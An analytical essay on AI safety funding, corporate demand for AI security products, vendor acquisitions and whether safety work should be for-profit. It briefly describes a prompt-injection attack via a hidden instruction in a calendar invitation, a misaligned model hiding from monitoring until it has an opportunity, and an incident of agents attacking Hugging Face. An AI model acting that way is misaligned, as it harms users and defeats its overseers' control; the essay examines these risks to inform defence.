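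There is a case for counting the money Anthropic raises as safety funding. NeuronFeed calls the company an "AI safety lab", and many people think of it that way. Anthropic publishes a lot of alignment research and shared the Future of Life Institute's best grade for existential safety. Someone who believes the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier could argue that all the money it raises contributes to safety.

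But a measure of safety funding should not depend on whether that theory about Anthropic's influence is true. Anthropic's investors were buying part of a fast-growing business. Benaich reports that the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI rose from about $30 billion a year at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by late summer. Anthropic needs capital mainly to train and run models, not for safety research. A classification based on stated purpose would also be hard to limit to Anthropic, since OpenAI too says it wants AI to benefit humanity.

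A better method is to count only the part of Anthropic's money that pays for safety. The company doesn't publish that figure, so any estimate is rough. Applying Olson's 3.4%, the share of staff working on safety at four companies, gives $3.2 billion and raises the overall share from 1.1% to 2%. Applying 15%, the share of safety papers among publications Strauss and colleagues collected from five companies, gives $14 billion and an overall share of 5%. The second figure is probably much too high, because publications overstate safety's share and training large models is so expensive. Even the lower estimate is more than the philanthropists together expected to give in 2026.

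### One safety dollar for every 250

People who work on AI safety often say that about $250 goes to AI capabilities for every dollar that goes to safety, but they rarely give a source. The closest match is a post by Apart Research, a safety research organisation. *AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it* compares more than $67 billion of yearly investment in AI with $250 million for AI safety, a ratio of 268 to 1. The post seems to date from around the start of 2024, because it describes 2024 and 2025 as the years when new tools for regulators would matter most.

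The post's ratio compared funding for a narrow kind of safety with AI investment of every kind, a distinction that got lost as people repeated it. The post did not claim that the whole $67 billion was for capabilities. When a reader pointed out that the total must include a lot of work on reliability, security, monitoring and oversight, the author replied, "You are completely right." If just a tenth of the $67 billion went to reliability and security, and that counted as safety, the ratio would be about 9 to 1.

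Newer figures give different answers again.

| Money for AI | Money for safety | AI dollars per safety dollar |
|---|---|---|
| $67 billion, Apart's figure | $250 million, Apart's figure | 268 |
| $258.7 billion, venture capital in 2025 | $550 million, grants in 2025 | 470 |
| $733 billion, planned capital spending in 2026 | $1.8 billion, expected grants in 2026 | 407 |
| $353.7 billion, assumed venture capital in 2026 | $1.8 billion, expected grants in 2026 | 197 |
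| The same, but with Anthropic's $95 billion moved to safety | $96.8 billion | 2.7 |

AI investment is still a few hundred times larger than safety philanthropy, so the ratio of 250 to 1 has held up surprisingly well as a rough estimate. It is wrong as a description of how AI companies divide their budgets, because neither number in it measures that. *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter* gives a higher ratio, putting spending on capabilities at 1,000 times spending on alignment. With the 2025 figure for venture capital, that would be correct only if alignment received about $259 million, roughly half of what the funders gave to safety in general. This is possible, since much of their money goes to other things, such as training programmes and policy.

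The Stanford economist Charles I. Jones has tried to work out how much the world ought to spend on AI safety, which these ratios can't show, from the value that people put on their own lives. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten) summarises his argument. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person. If AI poses a risk of that size, the United States should be willing to spend at least 1% of GDP, or about $290 billion, each year to reduce it. The argument does not depend on concern for future generations.

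The lower end of that range is already more than all the venture capital AI firms raised in 2025, and about 160 times the grants expected in 2026. On those numbers, Jones's figure exceeds 2026 grants by a little over two orders of magnitude, so the title's "more than 3" is out of date on that comparison. Many people would dispute the risk estimate. The assumption that money can buy a large reduction in risk is also weak, though less obviously so. Coefficient Giving says that there are "more promising projects than there are people to work on them", and that it is limited mainly by staff time. A field so short of people could not usefully spend $290 billion next year, though it might absorb far more than it does now if funders built it up steadily.

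### A year of safety work and a day at the labs

Another popular comparison comes from the State of AI Report, a widely read yearly review. Air Street Press wrote in October 2025 that 11 major American safety organisations would spend $133 million that year, "less than frontier labs burn in a day". A summary of Air Street Capital's *State of AI Report 2025* (2025) more precisely compares it with the leading labs' combined daily spending.

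The report's figure of $133 million a day comes to about $49 billion a year. To spend that much between them, OpenAI and Anthropic would have needed to spend about 1.6 times their combined revenue, even at the rate of about $30 billion a year they had reached by the start of 2026. The figure is easy to believe if it includes AI spending by Google and Meta, but it was probably too high for any single company whose main business was AI models. The word "burn" is also confusing, because investors normally use it for the cash a company loses after counting its revenue, and few readers would guess that the report meant total spending.

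The safety side of the comparison covers only 11 organisations in one country and leaves out the labs' own safety teams, which could easily have cost more than $133 million. It also became outdated quickly, as Coefficient Giving committed more than two and a half times that amount in August 2026 alone.

Nathan Benaich, who wrote the report, is described on its site as the founder of Air Street Capital, a venture firm that invests between $500,000 and $10 million in AI companies, including some in security and defence. The site calls the report independent because no AI vendor sponsors it, but Benaich still benefits as an investor when readers think the industry is large and important. It is less clear that he gains from calling safety budgets "anemic". The more likely problem is that this striking line, written for a launch essay, left out a qualification.

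Benaich's launch essay for the 2026 edition does not repeat the comparison. It gives more space to incidents, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The comparison can be updated with 2026 figures. The four companies' planned capital spending for the year comes to about $2 billion a day, so the $1.8 billion that safety funders expected to give that year would pay for less than one day of it.

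### Donations that depend on AI companies

Much of the money for safety now comes from wealthy people who made money from AI. Stan reports that Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Anthropic has since done so. The $40 billion is a projection and covers every cause, but if 5% went to safety, that would be $2 billion a year, more than all the funders in the bulletin expected to give in 2026. Coefficient Giving is already making larger grants, partly so that safety organisations will be big enough to use such money well.

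The same connection makes the funding fragile. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter relayed an AI model's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Jaan Tallinn, who pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient Giving's two main donors, have a lot of their wealth tied to AI. The same is true of the OpenAI Foundation and of AI company employees who plan to donate.

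In a crash, investment in AI and donations to safety would probably fall together, so the ratio between them might hardly change even as safety organisations laid people off. Another commenter suggested that this might be fine, because safety funding would matter much less if AI had stalled. But the funding would still matter if share prices collapsed and the research carried on, for instance because a government had taken it over.

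## What corporate buyers pay for as AI safety

Companies that use AI mostly want it to be accurate and secure. In a survey of about 500 organisations, 74% considered inaccuracy a relevant risk and 72% cybersecurity, compared with 12% for national security and 7% for physical safety. Vendors meet this demand with filters, tests and monitoring tools, and larger companies bought or agreed to buy at least ten such vendors in 2026. Some of the products would help contain a misaligned model, but corporate buyers pay very little for research into why a model might become misaligned.

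### The risks companies try to reduce

The consultancy McKinsey carried out the survey with Stanford HAI. According to McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), it ran from December 2025 to January 2026, and the respondents were responsible for AI governance, risk management or investment decisions, or had expertise in them. Stanford HAI dates the results to 2025 and compares them with those of a similar survey from 2024.

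| Risk | Considered relevant | Actively mitigated | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 74% | 71% | 3 |
| Cybersecurity | 72% | 61% | 11 |
| Regulatory compliance | 63% | 53% | 10 |
| Personal privacy | 54% | 44% | 10 |
| Infringement of intellectual property | 51% | 40% | 11 |
| Autonomous or unintended system actions | 44% | 29% | 15 |
| Damage to the organisation's reputation | 37% | 29% | 8 |
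| Explainability | 36% | 23% | 13 |
| Equity and fairness | 30% | 22% | 8 |
| Misuse of resources | 27% | 18% | 9 |
| Loss of jobs | 16% | 11% | 5 |
| Environmental impact | 14% | 6% | 8 |
| National security | 12% | 6% | 6 |
| Physical safety | 7% | 5% | 2 |
| Political stability | 4% | 3% | 1 |

The share of organisations working to reduce AI inaccuracy rose from 55% to 71% in a year. They have an obvious incentive, because a chatbot that invents a refund policy immediately costs its owner money.

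McKinsey highlights especially large gaps between concern and action on intellectual property and privacy, but in Stanford HAI's figures the widest gap is for autonomous or unintended actions. This category is also the closest to frontier safety, though most respondents were probably thinking of an agent that deletes the wrong files rather than one that resists its developers. The survey ended before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face later in 2026, so the 44% figure may understate current concern.

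The traditional subjects of responsible AI received less attention. The share of organisations mitigating fairness risks fell from 29% to 22%, and the share that considered privacy relevant fell from 60% to 54%. This may partly explain why no session title at HumanX mentioned either subject, but it can't fully explain the absence of privacy, which more than half of the respondents still considered relevant.

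Given the low figures for national security and physical safety, a vendor whose product prevented catastrophes would probably struggle to find customers among ordinary businesses. This doesn't mean that companies are careless. A supermarket whose chatbot suggests recipes, for example, has little influence on national security.

### Budgets and obstacles

Stanford HAI also reports how much companies expected to spend on responsible AI, including specialist staff, technical systems and legal advice.

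| Company revenue | Under $5 million | $5–25 million | $25 million or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1 billion | 80% | 18% | 2% |
| $1–10 billion | 59% | 32% | 9% |
| $10–30 billion | 44% | 43% | 13% |
| $30 billion or more | 18% | 41% | 41% |

Large companies spend more on responsible AI, but not obviously a larger share of their revenue. Spending $50 million takes 0.17% of revenue at a company with revenue of $30 billion, while spending $1 million takes 0.2% at one with revenue of $500 million.

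McKinsey reports that organisations investing at least $25 million in governing AI are far more likely to see a material benefit from AI, and concludes that this spending is "a key enabler of sustained value creation". The data don't establish that the spending causes the benefit, because very large companies are much more likely to spend this much, and a company that already profits from AI has more reason to pay for governing it.

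Gaps in knowledge and training were the most common obstacle to responsible AI, cited by 59%, followed by limited resources or budgets (48%), regulatory uncertainty (41%) and technical limitations (38%). Only 14% cited a lack of executive support.

Security and risk concerns were the main obstacle to wider use of agents, at 62%, compared with 38% each for technical limitations and regulatory uncertainty. This gives vendors a good sales argument, because a customer who trusts the controls can use more agents. It also means that some of the demand for safety comes from companies that want to use more AI.

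The 62% probably depends on who answered. SecureWorld's *Agentic AI Adoption Gap Is a Security and Change Management Problem* (2026) describes another McKinsey survey, of thousands of business leaders, in which the main obstacles were managing change and departments that work in isolation. Each group named the kind of problem it manages, which was risk in the first survey and organisation in the second. Both kinds of problem are probably real, but the 62% is a poor guide to how many companies would buy a security product.

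These figures are all self-reported, and many respondents were in effect rating their own work. A company could claim to be "actively mitigating" a risk whether it had a two-page policy or a team of engineers. The results on AI incidents are even less reliable, because only 8% of organisations, roughly 40, reported having any. The share of these organisations that rated their response "excellent" fell from 28% to 18%, a difference of about four organisations.

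The survey had no respondents from China. McKinsey also sells advice on the problems it describes, so it has a commercial interest in telling readers that they can't "buy and install" the necessary capabilities, though the claim is probably true.

### What the products do

Many vendors sell filters that check each message before it reaches the model and each answer before it reaches the user. The startup Lakera's filter also checks documents and other data the model retrieves. Check Point (2025), the security company that agreed to buy Lakera, reports that Lakera's filter detects more than 98% of attacks, raises false alarms less than 0.5% of the time and adds under 50 milliseconds of delay.

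Even at those rates, which the vendor reported itself, a filter handling a million requests a day, 100 of them attacks, would miss two attacks and could block about 5,000 innocent requests. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, a persistent attacker would have an even chance of getting through after about 35 attempts.

Other vendors sell adversarial testing, or red teaming. Dreadnode simulates attacks with more than 100 tactics and ranks the weaknesses it finds by severity, according to *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (Deutscher, 2026). Promptfoo automates similar tests while developers are still building a system. OpenAI (2026), which is buying the company, says Promptfoo can find problems such as data leaks, misused tools and agents that break company policy.

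Kerravala (2026) points out in *Fortinet’s Virtue AI acquisition rebalances the agentic AI security equation* that a new model version, data source or permission can change how an agent behaves after it has passed its tests. Vendors therefore also sell software that monitors agents while they are in use.

For example, such software is meant to stop an attack in which an agent reads a calendar invitation, obeys an instruction hidden in it and exposes files and passwords, although it had permission for every step. Otto (2026) explains in *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million* that Zenity's software learns what each agent is supposed to do and what it can reach, then enforces limits. F5, which manages and secures network traffic, can block the hidden instruction while letting the agent read the rest of the invitation. For agents that misbehave anyway, CrowdStrike has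 introduced a "kill switch" that lets an administrator shut an agent down, cut off its network access and prevent it from restarting.

Compliance software records tests, changes and approvals so that a company can show a regulator or customer what it did. These records reduce risk only if someone acts on them. Regulation creates much of the demand for this software. In the survey, 60% of organisations said the European Union's data protection law influenced their responsible AI decisions, 43% cited the EU AI Act, and 36% cited ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems.

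Insurance standards, such as those of the AI Underwriting Company, are the least developed of these products. Insurers would cover an agent's mistakes only if the agent had passed certain tests and its owner had certain controls in place, so careless companies would pay more or go without insurance. This should work best for frequent, moderate losses, because insurers need a history of claims to set a price.

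### Where the startups end up

Larger security companies often buy the startups that sell these products. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, bought Robust Intelligence in October 2024. SecurityWeek's *Cisco to Acquire AI Security Firm Robust Intelligence* reported that the startup had announced $44 million of funding and that Cisco was already an investor. Cisco now puts Robust Intelligence "at the core" of its AI Defense product.

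Palo Alto Networks completed its purchase of Protect AI in July 2025. It did not disclose the price. Constellation Research's *Palo Alto Networks acquires Protect AI, aims to secure AI ecosystems* (2025) puts it at about $500 million, citing GeekWire. Protect AI's chief executive became a vice-president for the buyer's AI security product, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Extends AI security leadership with comprehensive protection for the entire AI lifecycle* (2025). Two months later, Check Point agreed to buy Lakera and planned to build its AI security research centre around it.

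The pace of acquisitions increased in 2026. Palmer (2026), in *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup*, described bringing AI tools in-house as a theme of the year's deals. Besides the purchases by F5, CrowdStrike and OpenAI, Proofpoint bought Acuvity (CRN, *Proofpoint Expands AI Security Offerings With Acuvity Acquisition*), SailPoint bought Entro (Deutscher, 2026, *SailPoint acquires AI agent security startup Entro for reported $200M*) and Anthropic bought Opaque Systems (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems*). Palo Alto Networks (2026) announced that it would buy Koi, and also completed its purchase of Portkey.

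| Startup | Buyer | Speciality | Reported price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acuvity | Proofpoint | Governance and control of agents | – |
| Koi | Palo Alto Networks | Security for agents on employees' devices | – |
| Portkey | Palo Alto Networks | Security for agents | – |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | Adversarial testing | – |
| Entro | SailPoint | Security for agents | $200 million |
| Virtue AI | Fortinet | Filters and automated testing | – |
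| Opaque Systems | Anthropic | Protecting sensitive data with hardware | – |
| Fiddler AI and Dreadnode | CrowdStrike | Testing, filters and simulated attacks | $495 million for both |
| Zenity | F5 | Monitoring agents | $700 million |

The four startups with a reported price cost about $1.4 billion in total, not far short of the $1.8 billion that safety funders expected to give in 2026. But a purchase price goes mostly to founders, employees and investors, whereas a grant pays for future work. Startups can also be sold soon after raising money. Zenity (2026) raised $125 million in August, and F5 agreed to buy it four months later.

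A large buyer can spread a product much faster than a startup could. By November, three months after announcing the Virtue AI deal, Fortinet was using the startup's technology in a service that its firewall customers could turn on without installing anything new (Fortinet, 2026). The drawback is that a company founded to make AI safer may end up working on just one feature of a firewall.

OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo raises a different problem. More than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies use Promptfoo's tools, according to OpenAI, and some presumably use them to compare OpenAI's models with those of its rivals. Those companies will now depend on a tester that OpenAI owns. OpenAI has promised to keep developing Promptfoo's open-source version, which should at least let outsiders inspect the tests.

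Security or networking companies bought 11 of the 13 startups described here, and AI developers bought the other two. Neither developer seems to have been looking for alignment research. OpenAI wanted Promptfoo for Frontier, its platform for business agents, and Opaque's technology lets AI systems work with confidential data, which corporate customers want. These sales show who is willing to pay, but not what happens to a typical startup, because the list leaves out startups that failed or are still independent.

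### What carries over to frontier safety

Apart Research argued in *AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it* that commercial security work could build strong teams for later safety problems. It gave Lakera and Fiddler as examples of companies in the field, before either had a buyer. This view has some support. Cisco credits Robust Intelligence with research showing that further training can weaken a model's safeguards, which matters a great deal if the model could help someone build a weapon.

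Of the safety measures companies buy, filters and adversarial testing are the easiest to adapt to catastrophic risks. A filter that blocks instructions for making a pathogen uses much the same method as one that stops customer records from leaking, but it needs different examples and much more expert knowledge. Limits on permissions, monitoring and kill switches are close to what researchers call control.

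But most commercial security products are designed for cases where the agent is honest and the attacker is someone else. In the calendar example, the agent does harm because an outsider tricked it. A misaligned model might plan the harm itself, detect that software was monitoring it, and behave well until it had a good opportunity. F5 plans to use Zenity's picture of each agent to define normal behaviour for its own controls. If an agent had been deceptive from the start, those controls might treat its deception as normal.

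CrowdStrike's kill switch has a simpler weakness: a person has to decide to use it. Kerravala notes that agents act at machine speed, so the damage could be done before anyone notices. These products could still help against misalignment, because a model would have to get past them, and one that made mistakes might fail. But a company that has tested its defences only against hackers knows little about how well they would work against a capable model.

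Commercial interpretability products have less in common with interpretability research in AI safety than the shared name suggests. Fiddler's product helps developers find the step where an agent went wrong. That is useful for fixing a faulty agent, but it is very different from examining a model's internals to find out whether it is lying.

Work on a model's goals has the fewest customers. A bank can choose between models and restrict what they do, but it can't change how OpenAI or Anthropic trains them, so it has little reason to pay for better alignment training, tests for scheming, or models deliberately built with flaws for study. The natural customers are governments and a handful of frontier developers, which do much of the work themselves.

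Even a company that understood the risk would usually pay too little to prevent a catastrophe, because most of the harm would fall on other people. Suppose a company worth $100 million uses an agent with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 million a year, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $10,000 a year. A product that removed the risk for $50,000 a year would cost far less than the damage it prevented, but more than the company could expect to save by buying it.

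Insurance would not fix this by itself, since a policy pays only up to its limit and a company has no reason to buy cover for more than it has to lose. Regulation might, because companies already buy records and controls to comply with data protection law, and a legal duty to test agents for deception would create customers for those tests too.

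## Whether safety work should seek investors and customers

Supporters of safety companies want more startups selling safety products, though several accept that some of the most important problems will never have paying customers. Supporters and critics disagree mainly about whether a company that depends on selling such products will keep working on severe risks when other work pays better. Few such companies have existed for long, and the two sides draw opposite lessons from the largest, Anthropic.

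### What investors and customers could add

Most organisations devoted to AI safety are non-profits. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?*, an essay from April 2026, calls them fragile because they rely on a handful of grantmakers, whereas a startup that loses one investor can try dozens of others. The essay's example is the FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by the founders of a cryptocurrency exchange. The fund granted about $32 million to AI safety projects in six months, then closed when the exchange collapsed in 2022. Hundreds of millions of dollars expected for safety and related causes never arrived.

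Safety funding is still concentrated, since Coefficient Giving alone was expected to supply more than half of the grants in 2026. But money is less scarce than it was, and Coefficient Giving now complains more about a shortage of people. The argument for raising capital from investors is therefore strongest for work that needs a lot of computing. *The case for AGI safety products*, a personal post by a member of Apollo Research, predicts that automated safety research will be able to use $10 million to $100 million of computing in 2026 or 2027, and guesses that investors would provide such sums faster than philanthropists. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution was more than $100 million, so speed may matter more than the amount. The author has a stake in the question, because Apollo was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose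 against shareholders' profits.

Supporters also value revenue as a test of whether work is useful. A non-profit can spend years on research that pleases its funders but nobody uses. "If you have a business, you get rapid feedback from customers," Dave Orr wrote in a comment quoted in the for-profit essay. *AI Safety Needs Startups*, published by the training organisation BlueDot and also cited in the essay, argues that if people buy a product, they must want it.

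The same essay quotes Kat Woods on the other side, who replies that customers usually care about improving their own lives immediately, and that going fast in the wrong direction doesn't help. Suppose one monitoring tool catches 99% of data leaks and no sabotage by the AI itself, while another catches 90% of leaks and half of all sabotage. A bank that has suffered leaks but never sabotage will buy the first tool. The revenue from that sale would reflect the tool's value to the bank, even though the second tool is better for frontier safety.

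The argument that selling safeguards helps them spread is harder to dismiss. A paper helps only if engineers read it and have time to act on it, whereas a vendor can add a new safeguard for all its customers at once, as Fortinet did after buying Virtue AI. Governments can also more easily require a safeguard that is already on sale. Supporters compare AI with card payments, where the shop, the payment processor and the bank each have a chance to stop fraud. But selling has less of an advantage over publishing for methods that only a few frontier developers could use, because a good paper may be enough to reach them.

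Successful founders can also put their wealth back into safety. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that Anthropic has promised 5% or more of its shares to a fund for the public benefit, and that its founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. For every $1 trillion Anthropic is worth, 5% is $50 billion, almost 28 times the safety grants expected in 2026. But much of the money may go to causes other than safety, and the wealth comes from building frontier models, which many critics consider part of the problem.

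If safety products make money, ordinary companies will presumably sell them, and people who worry about catastrophe could work on something else. *The case for AGI safety products* replies that ordinary companies would act too late, because they respond to harm that has already happened, and would struggle to hire people who understand the risks. This argument is convincing for tools that detect deceptive models, but much less so for filters and security tests, which large security companies are already buying and selling.

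### Mission drift

Mission drift is an organisation's gradual move away from its founding purpose. *The case for AGI safety products* treats it as a serious danger, calls it "getting pulled sideways", and describes two ways it could happen to a startup that sells safety tests to AI developers. The developers might also want capability tests and training environments for their models, and pay more for these than for safety tests. Or the startup might find that a few developers are too small a market and start making different products for ordinary businesses.

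Each step comes with a plausible excuse. For example, founders can argue that capabilities work brings in money for safety research, or that building monitors for dull commercial failures may teach the team to build better monitors. According to the post, such arguments are sometimes true, which makes the bad ones harder to spot. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, has said he fears how easily founders could rationalise these decisions one at a time. A company that moved 5% of its remaining safety staff to other work each quarter would have fewer than half of its original safety staff still doing safety work after four years.

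Critics point to OpenAI. According to *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?*, it began as a non-profit in 2015, created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and by 2024 had dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing. Some critics say safety companies almost always end up making things worse.

Supporters answer that one or two famous cases do not establish a pattern, and that research groups also have bad incentives, such as pressure to publish in prestigious venues and please grantmakers. Both points are fair. But counting companies may be the wrong way to judge, because if 50 startups each do a little good and one speeds up the development of dangerous AI by a year, most people who worry about catastrophe would wish none of them had been founded.

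Some supporters don't see drift as a fault. A commenter on *The case for AGI safety products* argued that successful startups usually change direction at least once, so founders should sell whatever people will buy and return a year later, with more money and a larger team, to build a second product that does more for safety. Critics predict almost the same course, but without the return to safety. After a year, the company would have staff hired for the first product, customers who depend on it and investors who paid for its growth. Some founders would go back anyway, but it would be unwise to count on it.

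Founders can protect themselves to some extent. Apart Research's *AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it* advises them to take investment late, write bylaws and investor agreements that leave them in control, and avoid growing fast before they have both a product that sells and incentives that fit their purpose. This advice is sensible, but a company that follows it gives up much of the capital and speed that were the reasons for becoming a company.

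### Anthropic

Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021 with an emphasis on safety, and it became one of the leading developers of frontier models. Critics see this as the clearest case of drift away from safety. ControlAI campaigns for limits on powerful AI, and its list *Artificial Guarantees* contrasts Anthropic's pledge not to advance state-of-the-art capabilities with its claim that Claude 3.5 Sonnet "raises the industry bar for intelligence". A campaign group naturally picks the examples that look worst, but this claim is hard to reconcile with the pledge.

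Anthropic has also changed its responsible scaling policy, which sets out the safeguards it will have in place before models reach certain levels of danger. *Longitudinal review*, published on an anonymous site critical of the company, reports that Anthropic once promised in the policy to "pause training until" safeguards were ready. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and turned some of its main commitments into public goals.

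Later that month, Anthropic refused to relax a different set of rules. It would not let any military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that attack without human oversight, as WBUR (2026) reported, and the US defence secretary ordered the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk. The $200 million contract at stake was small compared with Anthropic's revenue, which reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter, but the designation could cost the company far more if military suppliers stopped using its models.

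The refusal shows that a company with many profit-seeking investors can accept a real loss on principle. It is weaker evidence about frontier safety, because turning down a customer is a much smaller loss than pausing the training of a new model while competitors continue. The refusal also did little to limit what the Pentagon could buy. In May the Pentagon announced deals with eight other companies for "lawful operational use" of their AI on classified networks, according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*.

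Whether this counts as drift depends partly on what Anthropic's purpose was. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity is better off in the long run. That purpose includes building advanced AI, so by this standard competing at the frontier is not drift. But someone who joined or funded Anthropic believing it would stay behind the frontier could reasonably feel misled.

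Anthropic's outside shareholders have little formal power, although critics often blame investors for drift. The founders control 50.1% of the votes in ordinary shareholder decisions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects three of the seven directors, and the shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, subject to the consent of a committee that the founders are expected to control. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at UC Berkeley, told Ortutay that the trustees might be unable to remove a majority of the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders would largely run the company as long as enough of them stayed, and that the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

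The pressure more likely comes from competition and the cost of keeping up. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion and its money on hand at $131 billion. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the company raised another $81.3 billion by going public in November. Together, these funds would cover little more than a quarter of the commitments. The rest has to come from customers, lenders or new investors, whatever voting rights those investors have. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's business plan as centered on using AI to build better AI, and says the company warned investors that it would lose to rivals if it failed. He also read the filing as saying that Anthropic would not slow down alone.

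Other developers have weakened their promises too. The Future of Life Institute found that the largest AI companies had retreated from key safety commitments, although Anthropic still ranked first with a C+, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Since this happened at companies with very different origins and owners, competition explains it better than anything peculiar to safety companies does.

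Anthropic is therefore a poor guide to what would happen to a company that sells monitoring software. Such a company doesn't have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars to stay in business, and if it drifted from its safety mission, it would probably become an ordinary security vendor. That would waste some talent and money but be a much smaller failure than the one critics see in Anthropic.

### Whether safety products speed AI up

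Another objection is that good safety products do harm by speeding up the adoption of AI. If companies hesitate to use agents because they are unreliable, fixing the agents removes a reason to wait. *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, which is about research inside the leading AI companies, argues that methods for inspecting and aligning models also help engineers turn them into products. It adds that research on dangerous capabilities can give people ideas for building them.

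A safety product can increase the expected number of accidents if it persuades a company to run more agents. If a company runs 100 agents and each has a 1% chance of causing a serious accident in a year, it should expect one accident that year. If a safety product halves the risk per agent and so persuades the company to run 300, the expected number rises to 1.5. The company might still be happy, because it has three times as many agents doing useful work, but people outside the company who could be hurt are worse off.

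Ralston describes the same effect as a benefit. He argues that safety creates the trust that progress requires, as it did in aviation, and that unless someone reduces AI's risks "the acceleration everyone wants will stall". The sceptics agree that safety products help sustain this acceleration, but they don't want it.

Supporters of startups reply that developers race because of money and national security, and would go on racing without better safety tools. This is probably right about the decision to train the next model, but it is less convincing about deployment, since security and risk concerns were the main obstacle to wider use of agents in McKinsey's survey. Removing that obstacle would also bring developers more revenue, some of which would pay for training. However, a small startup would probably add very little to an industry already spending hundreds of billions of dollars.

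The objection also applies to non-profits. If a charity publishes a better way to make models follow instructions, every developer can use it for free, which may have a larger effect than a startup selling it to 50 customers. Anyone who accepts the objection should therefore care more about which problem an organization works on than about its legal form, and prefer, for example, tests for deception to methods that make chatbots more obliging. A charity is freer to choose such tests because it doesn't have to sell a product.

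### Secrecy

A company that has paid for a discovery has a reason to hide it from competitors. If the discovery is a way to detect lying models, secrecy could leave most of the world's models without that safeguard. Supporters of commercial funding reply that the discovery might not be made without it. They also point out that companies sometimes give inventions away, as Volvo did with its patent on the three-point seat belt.

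That reply depends on startups bringing new people and money into safety. The money may well be new, but startups will often hire people who already work on safety. *The case for AGI safety products* says that those who understand these problems best mostly work at non-profits or frontier AI companies, so a new startup would have to hire many of them away. When a researcher leaves a non-profit for a startup and stops publishing, the public loses work it would otherwise have had.

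Non-profit bodies developed useful tools such as Inspect and Docent, which help researchers test and observe agents, but the post's author thinks companies could have developed them too. A company might have had the money to improve them faster. It might also have charged for them or kept the best features for customers, which would have hurt small research groups most.

### Investors and regulation

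Venture investors often own shares in AI developers and may oppose laws that would slow those companies down. Adekoya (2025) reviewed the public record of four large American venture firms and found few explicit policies on AI safety. One of them, Andreessen Horowitz, helped create Leading the Future, a political action committee (a group that raises and spends money on elections) that opposes restrictive AI laws. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the firm, has dismissed safety regulation as a "negative, risk-aversion frame".

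Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia Capital backed Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded to build superintelligent AI safely, in a $1 billion funding round. Investors can consistently support a company with a safety mission and oppose safety laws if they think companies will manage the risks better than governments. Andreessen Horowitz argues that open AI development lets many people contribute safeguards, and that heavy regulation could prevent this. Adekoya suspects that profit is the stronger motive, but acknowledges inferring this from public statements and lobbying.

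The financial conflict would exist even if everyone were sincere. For example, a fund might hold a $10 million stake in a safety startup and a $1 billion stake in an AI developer. If a law requiring independent safety tests doubled the startup's value and lowered the developer's by 2%, the fund would gain $10 million on the startup and lose $20 million on the developer. It would therefore have a reason to oppose the law, even though the law would help its own safety startup.

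Companies that sell safety tests and compliance software do well when governments require them, so an investor who owned only such a company would want those requirements. This could make safety companies useful allies for people who want regulation. But a company that sells filters might lobby to make filters mandatory, even where money spent on tests for deception would do more good. A company with a reputation for safety may also lobby in its own interest. ControlAI accuses Anthropic of lobbying against testing and auditing rules proposed in California.

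Founders who want to avoid this conflict can ask what else an investor owns. Specialised funds such as Ralston's should be less conflicted, though they have less money to invest.

### Work that nobody will buy

Ralston has doubts about relying on markets to address misalignment, the breakdown of a shared sense of reality, or permanent authoritarian rule through surveillance. He wants public investment, international cooperation and long-term research for all three.

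*The case for AGI safety products* describes theoretical research and most work on AI governance as poorly suited to for-profit companies. It says that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Alignment Research Center, two non-profits known for theory, should probably not become companies. Some other research could support a small consultancy, but the business would never grow fast enough to interest investors.

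Andon Labs, a safety startup, concedes less. It accepts that most of the problems lie in the future but expects a market to appear: "When people start feeling these pains, they will pay to have them solved." This works for problems that begin small and get worse, such as agents that make costly mistakes, but not if the first serious case is a catastrophe or if a model hides its aims well enough that nobody feels any pain beforehand. The Apollo post also says that people have to deal with extreme risks before they happen.

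The same post suggests giving researchers six months of funding to find out whether their work could become a product. The money would convert into shares if they started a company and into a donation if they started a non-profit. Researchers wouldn't have to choose a legal form too early, but a company could still drift from its safety goals years later.

### How far the cybersecurity analogy goes

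Supporters' favourite precedent is cybersecurity. Companies began to pay for protection as break-ins became more expensive, and according to Ralston the industry is now worth $300 billion. *The case for AGI safety products* puts IT security at 5–10% of the IT market. Four large technology companies planned to invest $733 billion in 2026, and the same share of that would be $37–73 billion, or 20 to 40 times the expected safety grants.

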